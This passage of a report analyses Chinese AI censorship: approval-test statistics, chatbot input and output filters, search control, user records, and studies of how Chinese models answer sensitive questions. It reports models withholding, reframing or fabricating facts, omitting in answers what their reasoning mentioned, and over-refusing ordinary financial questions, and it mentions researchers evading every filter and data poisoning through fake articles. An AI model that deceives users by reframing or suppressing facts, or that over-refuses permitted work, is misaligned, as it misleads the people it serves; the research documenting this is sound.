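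On a test of 300 questions, a 95 percent standard requires at least 285 refusals, so a model can fail to refuse at most 15 times and still pass. If its true refusal rate on such questions is r, and the results are independent, its chance of passing is the sum of C(300, i) × (1 − r)^i × r^(300 − i) for i from 0 to 15, where C(300, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of 300.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
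|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.13 percent |
| 95 percent | 57 percent |
| 97 percent | 98 percent |

A model that refuses 90 percent of the questions it should refuse would pass about once in 800 attempts, so its developer can't rely on retaking the test. A model at exactly 95 percent has slightly better than even odds, and one retake with new questions would raise them to 82 percent. The test for overblocking works the same way, except that the model must answer the questions instead of refusing them. A model exactly at both limits would pass both tests only about a third of the time, so a careful developer will aim for 97 percent or better on each.

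The test is easier than the formula suggests because developers assemble the questions themselves. If the set has only 500 questions, a sample of 300 covers most of it. A developer that used those questions in post-training could pass with a model that refuses a much smaller share of real users' questions. The CAC's own questioning before launch would be one safeguard.

### Repeated questions

Even a model that passes without any cheating on the test can't reliably keep information secret. At a 5 percent failure rate, a user who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer, as calculated earlier.

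To address this, the standard requires providers to monitor what people type and to announce in advance that they will take measures, such as suspending service, against anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy content or reaches a daily limit set by the provider. With a limit of five such entries a day, the chance of success within one day drops to 23 percent, and 20 attempts take four days. Questions that the monitoring doesn't detect don't count toward the limit, so the rule mainly catches people who ask directly.

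Suspension is a stronger deterrent when a user can't easily open another account. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), the July draft mentioned above, would require internet services to verify users' real identities. It would also forbid knowingly supporting people who help others obtain lawfully blocked information. With identities verified, asking a chatbot about June 1989 would leave a record under the user's real name, which is closer to what Roberts calls fear than to friction.

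### Models that run on a phone

A phone that runs a model locally can answer questions offline, when no company server can check the answers. The standard requires the provider to censor answers on the phone as well. Users must activate the service through an official channel. A security module on the phone then reviews the model's answers with a keyword list or similar technology. The module also keeps safety logs, which it must be able to upload when the phone is online or export locally. The provider updates the keyword list and fixes weaknesses in the model whenever the phone connects.

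This arrangement moves part of the cost per query from the company to the user, whose phone supplies computing power and storage. A phone that stays offline also keeps its old keyword list, so the weekly updates recommended in Appendix B may not reach it in time for a breaking story.

The CAC announced the filing of seven such services, including Apple's, in July 2026, and three more followed in September and October. Tate (2026) reports in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* that Apple will offer its AI features in China with Baidu and Alibaba as partners. Foreign companies can evidently enter this market, but they have to meet the same requirements.

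### Enforcement after launch

In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that by 20 June the regulator had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 pieces of content and closed 3,700 accounts. The main targets that officials publicized were face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels, not what chatbots say about politics. But the campaign also helped to enforce the filing requirement. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) lists unregistered AI services among the six kinds of violation that the CAC's Shanghai office pursued. By mid-June that office had taken down about 2,700 AI agents.

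The CAC looked more closely at developers in 2026. Yicai Global's *China Launches Campaign to Rectify Improper AI Content Production* describes a four-month campaign, announced on 30 April, to examine companies' registrations, safety reviews and the security of their training datasets. MLex (2026) reports that the authorities had removed more than 14,000 AI products and nine open-source datasets by early July.

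Nine datasets may matter more than it seems, since many developers can train on the same one. Still, the gap between the two figures is consistent with how much harder one kind of violation is to find. An official can spot an unregistered app in an app store, but has to go through a company's records to find out what its model trained on. Appendix B asks assessors to look at only 10 percent of the records on data sources. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Compliance is probably weakest in the vetting of training data.

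### What approval costs

The minimum testing is cheap for a company that can afford to train a large model. If it takes ten minutes to write and check a test question, one minute to read a training document and two minutes to grade an answer, then writing 3,000 questions takes 500 hours, checking 4,000 documents by hand takes 67, and grading 1,600 answers takes 53. The total is about four months' work for one person. These times are guesses, but the testing would still be cheap if each task took three times as long.

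Safety training costs more. Developers teach a model what to refuse using examples that people have labeled, and the standard requires a reviewer other than the labeler to approve every one. The company must also train and test its labelers. Labeling 100,000 examples at two minutes each and reviewing them at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Companies also need enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, so this cost rises with use.

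Some companies pay for help with the approval test. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that specialist agencies had emerged to prepare developers for it. Their existence suggests that guessing what the regulator wants is a bigger difficulty than the amount of work. Recovering from an unclear rejection, like the one the Hangzhou company received, takes months, and a competitor may release a better model in that time.

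Delay should be a smaller problem after approval. A company must reassess its model after every "important" update, but it does the assessment itself, and the standard doesn't define "important". In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing of one service out of more than 1,100. Chinese developers presumably updated far more models than that, so most updates apparently go out without a new filing.

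All of this favors large companies, which can spread the fixed cost over more users. Local registration reduces this advantage, because 955 apps and functions are using models whose developers have already paid for testing. Filing added 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 added in all of 2025. That growth would be surprising if compliance costs were keeping most developers out, although nobody can count the companies that never applied.

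The state bears a small share of the cost. Central officials completed 133 filings in those two months, about two a day, while companies paid for the question sets, the keyword lists and the people who maintain them. Each developer prepares its own question set and keyword list, so the industry does much of the same work hundreds of times. A single official question set would be cheaper, but it would have the same drawback for the regulator as an official list of forbidden words.

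### Censorship and the quality of models

Vetting could also harm companies in a less visible way, by making their models worse. The political scientist Eddie Yang's "digital dictator's dilemma" is a related argument about AI that governments use for censorship. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so their data contains less information about what dissent looks like. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that more prior censorship and repression made an AI censor less accurate. The loss was larger during crises, when people suddenly say what they think. More data of the same kind didn't easily solve the problem, though data from freer societies helped.

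The success of Chinese models is weak evidence against Yang's argument. By late 2026, after three years under the Interim Measures, the best of them were only months behind the strongest American ones. Their high benchmark scores show that censorship hasn't crippled Chinese AI in general, but benchmarks mostly test mathematics, programming and science, and censors remove little that a model needs for those subjects. Yang's argument concerns the narrower skill of recognizing political discontent, and a model that is excellent at algebra could still fail to understand a new protest slogan.

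The approval standard may even reduce that weakness. To pass, each developer has to collect thousands of forbidden keywords and questions. The standard also suggests building a labeled set of safety examples and storing it separately from other data. Developers therefore keep an organized record of the material that censorship removes from public view. This record helps with subjects that censors already know about, but a crisis brings new ones, and weekly keyword updates can include a new slogan only after somebody has noticed it.

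Foreign data also helps, as Yang's result would predict. The government permits its use, which lets developers import information that censorship has made scarce in China, and accepts the risk that some unwelcome facts will come in too.

Vetting could still lower quality in subjects close to politics. A developer that drops a foreign newspaper because of its China coverage also loses the paper's reporting on elections in Brazil and interest rates in Europe. Other sources can replace much of this, so the effect is likely to be small if one newspaper is dropped and larger if most independent news sites fail the 5 percent test. Users would notice thin or dated answers about the world, but few would connect them to a rule about training data.

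### Training on the answers of foreign models

Developers can also get foreign information secondhand through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American models are trained on many of the sites that Chinese developers have to exclude, so their answers could bring back facts that source vetting removed.

The standard's main text has no special rule for training on a foreign model's answers, but it defines training data as everything that serves directly as input for training, so these answers fall under the usual checks. They would pass the source check easily. For example, if one in a thousand of ten million answers, nearly all about programming and mathematics, contained a forbidden fact, the collection would include 10,000 forbidden answers but, at 0.1 percent, would be far below the 5 percent limit. The later filtering should catch those that use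 obvious keywords, but it could miss a polite, indirect summary of a sensitive event, which language models are good at writing.

Whether this happens on a meaningful scale can only be inferred. The rules would allow it, but that doesn't show that any Chinese model learned about June 1989 from an American one. Pre-training is a more likely route because it involves far more text, and the filters have plenty of chances to miss something, as with the 40 million documents in the earlier example.

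Another question is whether harmless answers could pass on forbidden knowledge to a model trained on them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that models trained on number sequences written by another model picked up some of that model's preferences, even though the numbers never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, as a Chinese developer's own model and a closed American one normally would. The experiments also dealt with preferences and behavior rather than facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

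A cautious developer could avoid asking the foreign model about politics. It would lose nothing in programming or mathematics, the main reasons to copy a stronger model.

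## Filters and search control in five Chinese chatbots

Vetting and safety training can't rule out forbidden text, so Chinese chatbot services also use separate programs to check questions, search results and answers. Ablove and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of these programs, testing Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen between 9 and 16 March 2025.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese (the script used on the mainland) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Their software typed each question into a new chat at human speed, with web search switched on. It ran the whole set five times, making 1,200 attempts per service.

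The researchers used the decrypted traffic to distinguish a filter's block from a refusal the model wrote. Users often can't tell the two apart, since DeepSeek's input filter, for instance, gives no warning that it has intervened. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that trained behavior and external filters look alike from outside in closed models generally.

### The path of one question

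"Who is the leader of China?" is a harmless question, but a correct answer contains a name that censors watch closely. When Ablove and colleagues asked Kimi in simplified Chinese, the input filter blocked the question and the server returned an error. The filter let the same question through in traditional Chinese. The input filters seem to work by matching words, since every question they blocked contained at least one combination of keywords that triggered the block by itself. Kimi's keyword list may have lacked an entry in traditional characters.

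If the question passes, the service decides whether to search the web. Baidu-Chat searches for the question as the user typed it, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao write several variations. Baidu-Chat can still stop after announcing what it will search for but before sending any results.

Otherwise the links go to the user's browser. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat can also block at this point, before the model starts writing. When Kimi does, its server sends the browser a command to remove the search results it just delivered.

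Finally, the model writes its answer, and an output filter checks the text as the server sends it in pieces. DeepSeek's model answered the question about China's leader by naming Xi Jinping, but the filter cut the answer off in at least four of five runs in each language.

By then most of the answer has usually left the server. DeepSeek and Qwen sent blocked answers that were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sends the whole answer but displays only a fragment, sometimes a word or two. A company could prevent these leaks by holding each answer until the filter had checked all of it, but then every user would have to wait, including the great majority who ask about nothing sensitive.

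### How much each service blocks

The five companies work under the same rules, but their filters differ greatly. In the first three columns below, a question counts as blocked if the service blocked it in at least one of five runs. The last column shows the share of all 1,200 attempts that the service blocked, calculated from the study's totals.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | All attempts |
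|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% | 42% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% | 32% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% | 19% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% | about 19% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% | at most 6% |

These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose questions they expected to cause trouble. They do show how differently companies guess where the unwritten limits lie, with Baidu far more cautious than ByteDance.

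Doubao's low figures don't show that it is the least censored of the five, because the table excludes refusals that the model writes itself and answers that repeat the official position. A model that has learned to avoid a subject triggers its filters less often.

The input filters of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English. Qwen's filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when the researchers asked them in English, but the service usually answered them in full in Chinese. Ablove and colleagues don't say why. Perhaps the company trusts its model to give the official position in Chinese and is less sure that it will in English.

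### Why the output filter works only some of the time

The input filters blocked the same questions run after run, but the output filters were inconsistent. Ablove and colleagues counted 349 cases in which a service's output filter blocked a question at least once. The filter blocked the question every time in only 29 of those cases, or 8 percent.

The difference arises because an input filter checks the same question each time, so a fixed list of words gives the same result, while an output filter checks a new answer each time, which varies because the model picks each word partly at random. Suppose a model mentions a forbidden name in 60 percent of its answers to a question, and the filter catches the name every time. The service would block 60 percent of attempts, but it would block five in a row only about 8 percent of the time (0.6^5). That happens to match the measured figure, although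 the real chance of a block varies a lot between questions.

Like the Great Firewall's blocking of proxy traffic, this filtering is probabilistic. But its results can be unpredictable even if the filter follows a fixed rule, because the text it checks keeps changing.

The figure of 29 in 349 somewhat exaggerates the inconsistency. If Kimi blocks a question after the search in one run and at the output stage in the next, the output filter looks unreliable even though the user got nothing either time. This matters because post-search blocks made up 31.5 percent of Kimi's blocks. Counting blocks at every stage avoids the problem. By that count, questions that a service blocked at least once were blocked in an average of 2.6 of the five runs on DeepSeek, 2.7 on Baidu-Chat and 3.3 on Kimi. Someone who asks a blocked question again will therefore often get some kind of answer.

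An answer that passes the filter may still omit the fact, because the filter blocks answers that contain the content it screens for. In the example above, the 40 percent of answers that pass are exactly those that leave out the name, so a user could ask repeatedly without seeing it. In the formula for repeated attempts, q must therefore be the probability that an answer both contains the fact and passes the filter, which may be far lower than the share of answers that pass.

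Real filters make mistakes, and Ablove and colleagues evaded the input and output filters for every blocked question they tried. Users can also see part of an answer before it disappears. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared on the screen, but the entire list vanished when the chatbot reached "Liu", the first syllable of Liu Xiaobo's name. The user still learned that there was a laureate called Liu whom the service wouldn't name, which is much more than a blocked web page reveals.

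Companies have evidently decided to tolerate answers disappearing after they are displayed, because this was still happening in late 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports a November test of nine models, four of them Chinese, on questions about feminism in China. In two cases, text appeared on the screen and then disappeared.

Blocking at the output stage wastes the money spent generating the text, but the amount is small. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged outside developers $2.19 per million output tokens for its R1 model. If that price covered its costs, discarding a 1,000-token answer cost at most about a fifth of a cent, and discarding a million such answers at most about $2,200. Blocking at the input stage is even cheaper because the service neither searches nor generates anything. Annoying a user who was halfway through reading is probably a bigger drawback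 of output blocking than the expense.

### What the chatbot gets to read

The simplest way for a company to control what its chatbot finds on the web is to keep it from searching. For questions that passed each service's input filter, Ablove and colleagues recorded how often the service completed a search and how often it then answered without being blocked.

| Service | Completed a search | Links per question | Unblocked after a search | Unblocked without one |
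|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 98% | 5.2 | 95% | 80% |
| Baidu-Chat | 89% | 23.6 | 65% | 2% (search abandoned) |
| Kimi | 81% | 27 | 67% | 91% |
| Doubao | 60% | 6 | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 18 | 22% | 88% |

DeepSeek stands out because it rarely searched, even with search switched on, and when it did, its filters blocked more than three-quarters of the attempts. The search results may have introduced names and events that triggered the output filter. But DeepSeek chose when to search, and it may have done so mostly for the questions most likely to be blocked anyway. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If search results do trigger the filter, DeepSeek has an incentive to search less, which gives its users older and less detailed answers.

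When the services do search, they favor their owners' websites. Baidu-Chat returned a baidu.com link 45 percent of the time, and 22 percent of Doubao's results came from Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform. More recently, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 160,860 citations from Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao for *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* In Doubao's phone app, a single domain accounted for 28.6 percent of citations, which they attribute to a concentration on the ecosystem of Douyin, ByteDance's video app. DeepSeek drew on the widest range of sources, with about 5 percent of citations from its top domain.

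ByteDance and Baidu have ordinary commercial reasons to send users to their own pages, but doing so also saves them money on censorship. Their reviewers have already removed forbidden material from Toutiao and Baidu's sites, as the law requires, so a chatbot that reads mainly those pages gets censored sources. DeepSeek has no news platform, which may be one reason it relies so heavily on its output filter.

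Zhen and colleagues, who work for a Beijing technology company, asked chatbots 614 questions. The questions covered subjects such as projectors, hotels and public housing, so the results don't show what chatbots cite on politics. Government sites supplied only 4.5 percent of the citations, compared with 28.8 percent for news media and 16.4 percent for social media and independent creators. On legal questions, the share from government sites was higher, at 14.7 percent. Official influence over ordinary answers therefore has to work mostly through the media and platforms that the state supervises.

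#### Blocked websites in the results

Some services also retrieved pages that people in mainland China can't open. Ablove and colleagues listed the ten domains that each service returned most often, 33 in all, and found that the Great Firewall blocked seven of them, including Wikipedia, the BBC, the *New York Times* and Human Rights Watch. Qwen found Wikipedia pages in 373 attempts and answered without a block in 339 of them. It found pages from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, in 78 attempts and answered in 68. DeepSeek was much stricter, answering only five of the 33 attempts in which it had found Wikipedia pages.

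A chatbot like this could make some facts easier to find. The company's server does the searching, so the chatbot can summarize a foreign page that a user on the mainland may not be able to open without a VPN.

One reason for caution is that none of the testing took place in mainland China. Ablove and colleagues worked mainly from the United States and found the same pattern of input blocking in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but the companies could give mainland users a different set of pages. Another reason is that a chatbot can list a link without using the page in its answer. Zhen and colleagues found that little or nothing from the cited page could be traced in the answer for more than half of citations, though a Doubao model did the scoring.

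They also found that the app and website of the same service shared only about half of their source domains. A researcher who tests one version can't assume that people using the other get the same information.

#### Blocks set off by what the search found

A filter that checks retrieved pages as well as questions can block users who aren't asking about politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) gave models questions about companies along with passages from their annual reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. References to the Hong Kong protests also triggered refusals, even when they appeared in foreign companies' reports, while no model from outside China refused any of the questions.

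The Chinese providers' models refused 18 of 23,736 attempts, or about one in 1,300. Most customers would never notice such a low rate of overblocking, but an analyst who covers Chinese state-owned companies would, because their reports routinely quote the country's leaders. The refusals also depended on how the request arrived. Moonshot's own service rejected 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through an intermediary. The filter is therefore tied to a particular route into the service, and customers who use another route may not encounter it.

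### When the news is newer than the model

A model can't have learned about events that happened after its training ended. A chatbot's answers about those events depend on what its search finds and what its filters allow, so questions about them show retrieval control most clearly.

In August 2025, police in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, beat people who were protesting against the official response to a case of teenage bullying. By 5 August, Weibo was blocking searches about the incident. China Media Project, a research group, entered the phrase "Jiangyou police" into several chatbots on their companies' websites. Kimi and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 immediately refused to answer. DeepSeek began to describe the protests and then deleted its answer. The model had evidently found the news, and only the output filter kept the answer from the user.

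When the researchers entered "Jiangyou police beat people" into Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, a statement appeared all at once instead of word by word. It called the phrase inaccurate "because police are law enforcement officers who maintain social order" and warned against spreading unverified information. Somebody at Baidu had apparently written a reply for this particular event within days. Preparing a statement takes more work than blocking a keyword, but unlike a block, it may lead a user who knows nothing about the protests to believe that they were a rumor.

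The chatbots differed in how much they withheld. Doubao gave information about the bullying but also suggested changing the subject. Ernie and Kimi both recognized a nickname that internet users had adopted for the city and gave some details, while DeepSeek still refused.

In April 2025, a driver deliberately hit a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang. Most of the chatbots had no information about it, but Kimi gave a detailed account that drew on articles that had since disappeared from WeChat. So chatbots can sometimes make censored facts easier to find, at least until the company behind them notices.

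Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen on a July 2025 scandal in which food containing industrial pigments gave hundreds of children lead poisoning. At the height of the controversy, DeepSeek reframed the issue, replying that "the government's priority is to protect people's lives and health" and that an investigation was under way. Follow-up questions about who was responsible got similarly vague replies, which left out what a worried parent would most want to know.

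It is less clear why DeepSeek left the facts out. It may have searched and not used the results, or it may not have searched at all and answered with phrases learned in training. Reporters Without Borders judged only what appeared on the screen, across about 30 topics and more than 100 prompts, using accounts that gave their location as New York. DeepSeek seldom searched in the March tests, so the second explanation is quite possible.

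NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked five Chinese models about China's alleged seizure of Sandy Cay, a reef that the Philippines also claims. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, all five gave the Chinese government's position and left out the Philippine one. It is again unclear whether the models took that position from news they had just retrieved, because China's claims in the South China Sea are old enough for any model to have learned them in training. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, argues that Chinese information control has always involved choosing what people are given as well as withholding things from them. Search lets a company make that choice for events missing from its model's training data.

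Delaying a story can also help censors. Zhen and colleagues found that for time-sensitive questions, the number of cited pages fell by half with every 39 days of age. At that rate, about seven in eight cited pages are less than four months old. If news follows the same pattern as the consumer questions they studied, censors who keep a story off domestic websites for its first few months will remove most of what a chatbot would have cited about it. Articles published later would still be available, but fewer people would be asking about the story by then.

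### Rules about sources

Chinese search engines answer some sensitive searches only from approved sources, but no list of approved sources for chatbots appears to be public. The closest thing to a rule on chatbots' sources is the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of its April 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI. In the English version from GMT8 Press, the problems to be corrected include links to illegal and harmful information in generated answers. A company can therefore be held responsible for the links in its chatbot's answers as well as for what its model writes.

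The notice gives companies a reason to drop foreign news sites, but not all of them have done so. On 17 November 2026, AIthropology Lab asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts and accounts. DeepSeek found 29 results and opened five, including a report from the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, and two Chinese reports about accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism". It had begun to summarize them when the testers saved the page. A user writing in Chinese from the mainland might have got different results.

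The same campaign covers "data poisoning", which MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists among the risks that the regulator added this year. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on state television in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features and used software to produce more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models were ranking the wristband highly.

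An invented product is an easy case because no true articles compete with the fake ones. But the demonstration shows that a company can't fully control what its chatbot retrieves as long as the chatbot reads the open web. Anyone who can publish there can influence the answers, possibly including people the government wants to silence. A warning from China's Ministry of State Security, published by Huanqiu as *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, describes how a small amount of false content can become a chatbot's "standard answer" and counts this among the dangers to political security.

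The obvious way to protect shoppers from nonexistent products like the wristbands is to limit chatbots to well-established sources. In China, this would also move answers closer to what licensed media report, so a company could tighten political control without ever treating it as censorship. The campaign has put pressure on companies to act. By July, the Cyberspace Administration of China had reported the removal of more than 6 million pieces of illegal information in the campaign's first phase, although that total covers much more than chatbot answers.

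### A record of who asked what

The draft rules of July 2026 would require internet services to verify users' identities. Chatbot services already do much of this through phone numbers. Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese services commonly require a code sent by text message to open an account, and that many accept phone numbers from only a few countries, or from mainland China alone. Mainland numbers are tied to their owners' identity cards. A company that knows the number can link a question to a named person, or help the police do so, which adds fear to the friction of filters and search control.

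The services also record a lot about each conversation. Throughout a chat, Doubao keeps open a connection that carries the conversation's identification number, any warnings, and the user's country and internet address. Baidu-Chat sends the full text of the question along with its check that the user is human. Qwen assigns subject labels to the questions it doesn't block, and its labels for the researchers' questions included "Politics" and "Censorship". Doubao assigns each exchange a risk code from 0 to 13, and every exchange it blocked had one of four codes. Labels like these would make it easy to find everyone who had asked about a forbidden subject.

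DeepSeek and Kimi both send usage data, including user and session numbers, to an analytics service owned by a ByteDance subsidiary. Doubao, Kimi, Baidu-Chat and Qwen all sent data to servers in China, even though the researchers were outside the country. Ablove and colleagues traced where the data goes but not who reads it, and they report no case of anyone getting into trouble for asking a chatbot a question.

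A record of someone's questions to a chatbot, in their own words, would reveal more than most traces of VPN use, which can show the authorities that a person has a VPN but not what that person read. People also tell chatbots things they would never post in public, so the records could expose doubts that social media censors cannot see.

The records' effect on behavior depends on what users believe. For a user with no fear of trouble, another attempt is worth making as long as qB is greater than a, the cost of asking. If the user sees a chance r of getting into trouble, with a loss of L, the condition becomes qB > a + rL. If a civil servant puts the chance at one in 1,000 and the loss in pay and promotion at 200,000 yuan, the risk adds an expected cost of 200 yuan to each question, more than most people would pay to satisfy their curiosity. The records don't deter someone who never thinks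 about them, because r is then zero.

Most people are probably closer to the second case, since very few respondents in the surveys Roberts cites gave fear as a reason for not getting around the Firewall. But a visible block shows users that the service has detected their question, and asking again adds another entry under the same phone number. Repeating a question is the best way to get past an unreliable output filter, and these records discourage users from doing it.

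## What Chinese models say about sensitive subjects

Once a question has passed a service's filters, the answer depends largely on how the developer trained the model. Researchers usually study these answers through the interfaces that companies sell to programmers, which may not have the same filters as the consumer apps. A model can withhold a fact by refusing to answer or by reframing the subject. Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice that a reframed answer leaves something out.

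### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Because a model's answers vary, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

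When Pan and Xu asked about sensitive subjects in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 3 percent of the time. These models are now old. Pan and Xu tested DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o in early 2025 and the other seven in 2023. They counted short replies containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know" as refusals, so in some cases the model may simply have lacked the answer.

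Weaker engineering, different customers or gaps in the training data could also make Chinese models refuse more. To test these explanations, Pan and Xu separately examined 30 of the questions that covered less sensitive subjects and could be looked up on Baidu. The Chinese and American models differed much less on these questions, although a general weakness should have affected those answers too. Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, as they would if censorship had reduced the Chinese text available for training, but language made less difference than the model's country of origin.

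One of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least. That is consistent with regulation causing refusals, but this is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the result. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown causation.

DeepSeek gave answers that missed every key part of the truth about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were in the same range as OpenAI's models. So BaiChuan, which refused most often, generally withheld facts without inventing others.

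Pan and Xu found three kinds of false answer. Some answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as such and that everyone must obey the law. Others avoided the point. One answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and said the government managed the internet lawfully to create "a clean space". Others were fabricated, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist. Avoidant answers may be the hardest to catch, because every sentence in them can be defensible.

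### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025 by asking it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese censors have removed.

Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases, about 11 percent, the topic appeared in the model's visible reasoning but none of its keywords appeared in the answer. This omission never occurred with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. It was most common with law, politics and history, and never occurred with the environment or technology, even though censors had also removed articles on those two subjects. The affected topics mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

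The refusal rates for DeepSeek from early 2025 are 2 percent in the audit and 36 percent in Pan and Xu. They differ partly because the audit counted only errors and blanks as refusals, whereas Pan and Xu also counted apologies. The audit also asked for comments on social issues, which a model can answer with generalities, while many of Pan and Xu's questions were about specific people and events.

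A second test in the audit is less convincing. The researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "fact" and "objective" often appeared in V3's replies but not in R1's answers. So did "review", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which someone might use to critique an essay. V3 may sometimes have been commenting on the text it received, in which case the missing words don't show what R1 suppressed. The keyword comparison avoids this problem because it uses only R1's reasoning and answers.

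### The models of 2026

On 28 September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a larger test of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article about the test, Aleph Alpha's grading system rated 17 to 41 percent of answers from six Chinese models as balanced. The other answers repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or were refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two-thirds of the questions.

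The American model Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70 percent of the time, and the French model Mistral Small 92 percent. Because Claude failed on three answers in ten, the grading must be strict or must penalize faults other than loyalty to Beijing, so the Chinese models' low scores don't measure censorship alone. Jarvis AI also points out that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, and so has a commercial interest in making Chinese competitors look bad.

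In one of Aleph Alpha's examples, Qwen 3.6 answered a question about censorship in the United States. It began with a fairly balanced description but ended with an unsolicited defense of how China governs the internet.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, found a similar division a few weeks later. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reports that DeepSeek's latest model refuses many political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions. Some also criticize the government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others.

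The comparison depends on how testers score a refusal. Ozerov lets readers count it as neutral, count it as fully favorable to China, or exclude it. That choice could change the result considerably for a model that refuses as often as DeepSeek's. The study counts an answer as leaning toward China if it agrees with an official position or describes the government favorably, so a true statement could qualify.

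The same model may give testers outside China more candid answers than it gives people inside the country. Chinese models gave more favorable answers about China when Ozerov asked in Chinese than in English. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally made its answers less favorable. Answers also became less favorable when the models ran inside software for coding agents.

### From refusal to reframing

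Tests of image-reading models show how one company's products have changed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested seven Chinese and two foreign models on 200 images, such as the photograph of a man standing in front of tanks in Beijing in 1989. In most trials they asked the model to describe an image, and in others they gave it only the subject's name. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 graded all 21,708 answers for refusal and, separately, for whether the answer advanced the government's account.

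Four of the seven Chinese models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The table shows the share of each kind of answer and the median length of the answers that weren't refusals.

| Model | Refused | Advanced the official account | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

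Yang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from visible to invisible censorship. They call the trend descriptive because it covers only four generations of models, which also differ in size and design.

The drop in refusals is too small to explain the rise in official framing. Even if Qwen3.5 had used official framing every time Qwen2-VL refused to answer, that would account for less than a third of the increase. Most of the new framing must have replaced other kinds of answers, perhaps descriptions by a model that didn't recognize the subject of the image. A model shown tanks on a street can repeat the official account only if it recognizes Beijing in 1989. The newer models' answers are also about four times as long, which leaves more room for an official phrase. So the increase could come partly from better recognition and longer answers, without any change in what Alibaba wanted hidden.

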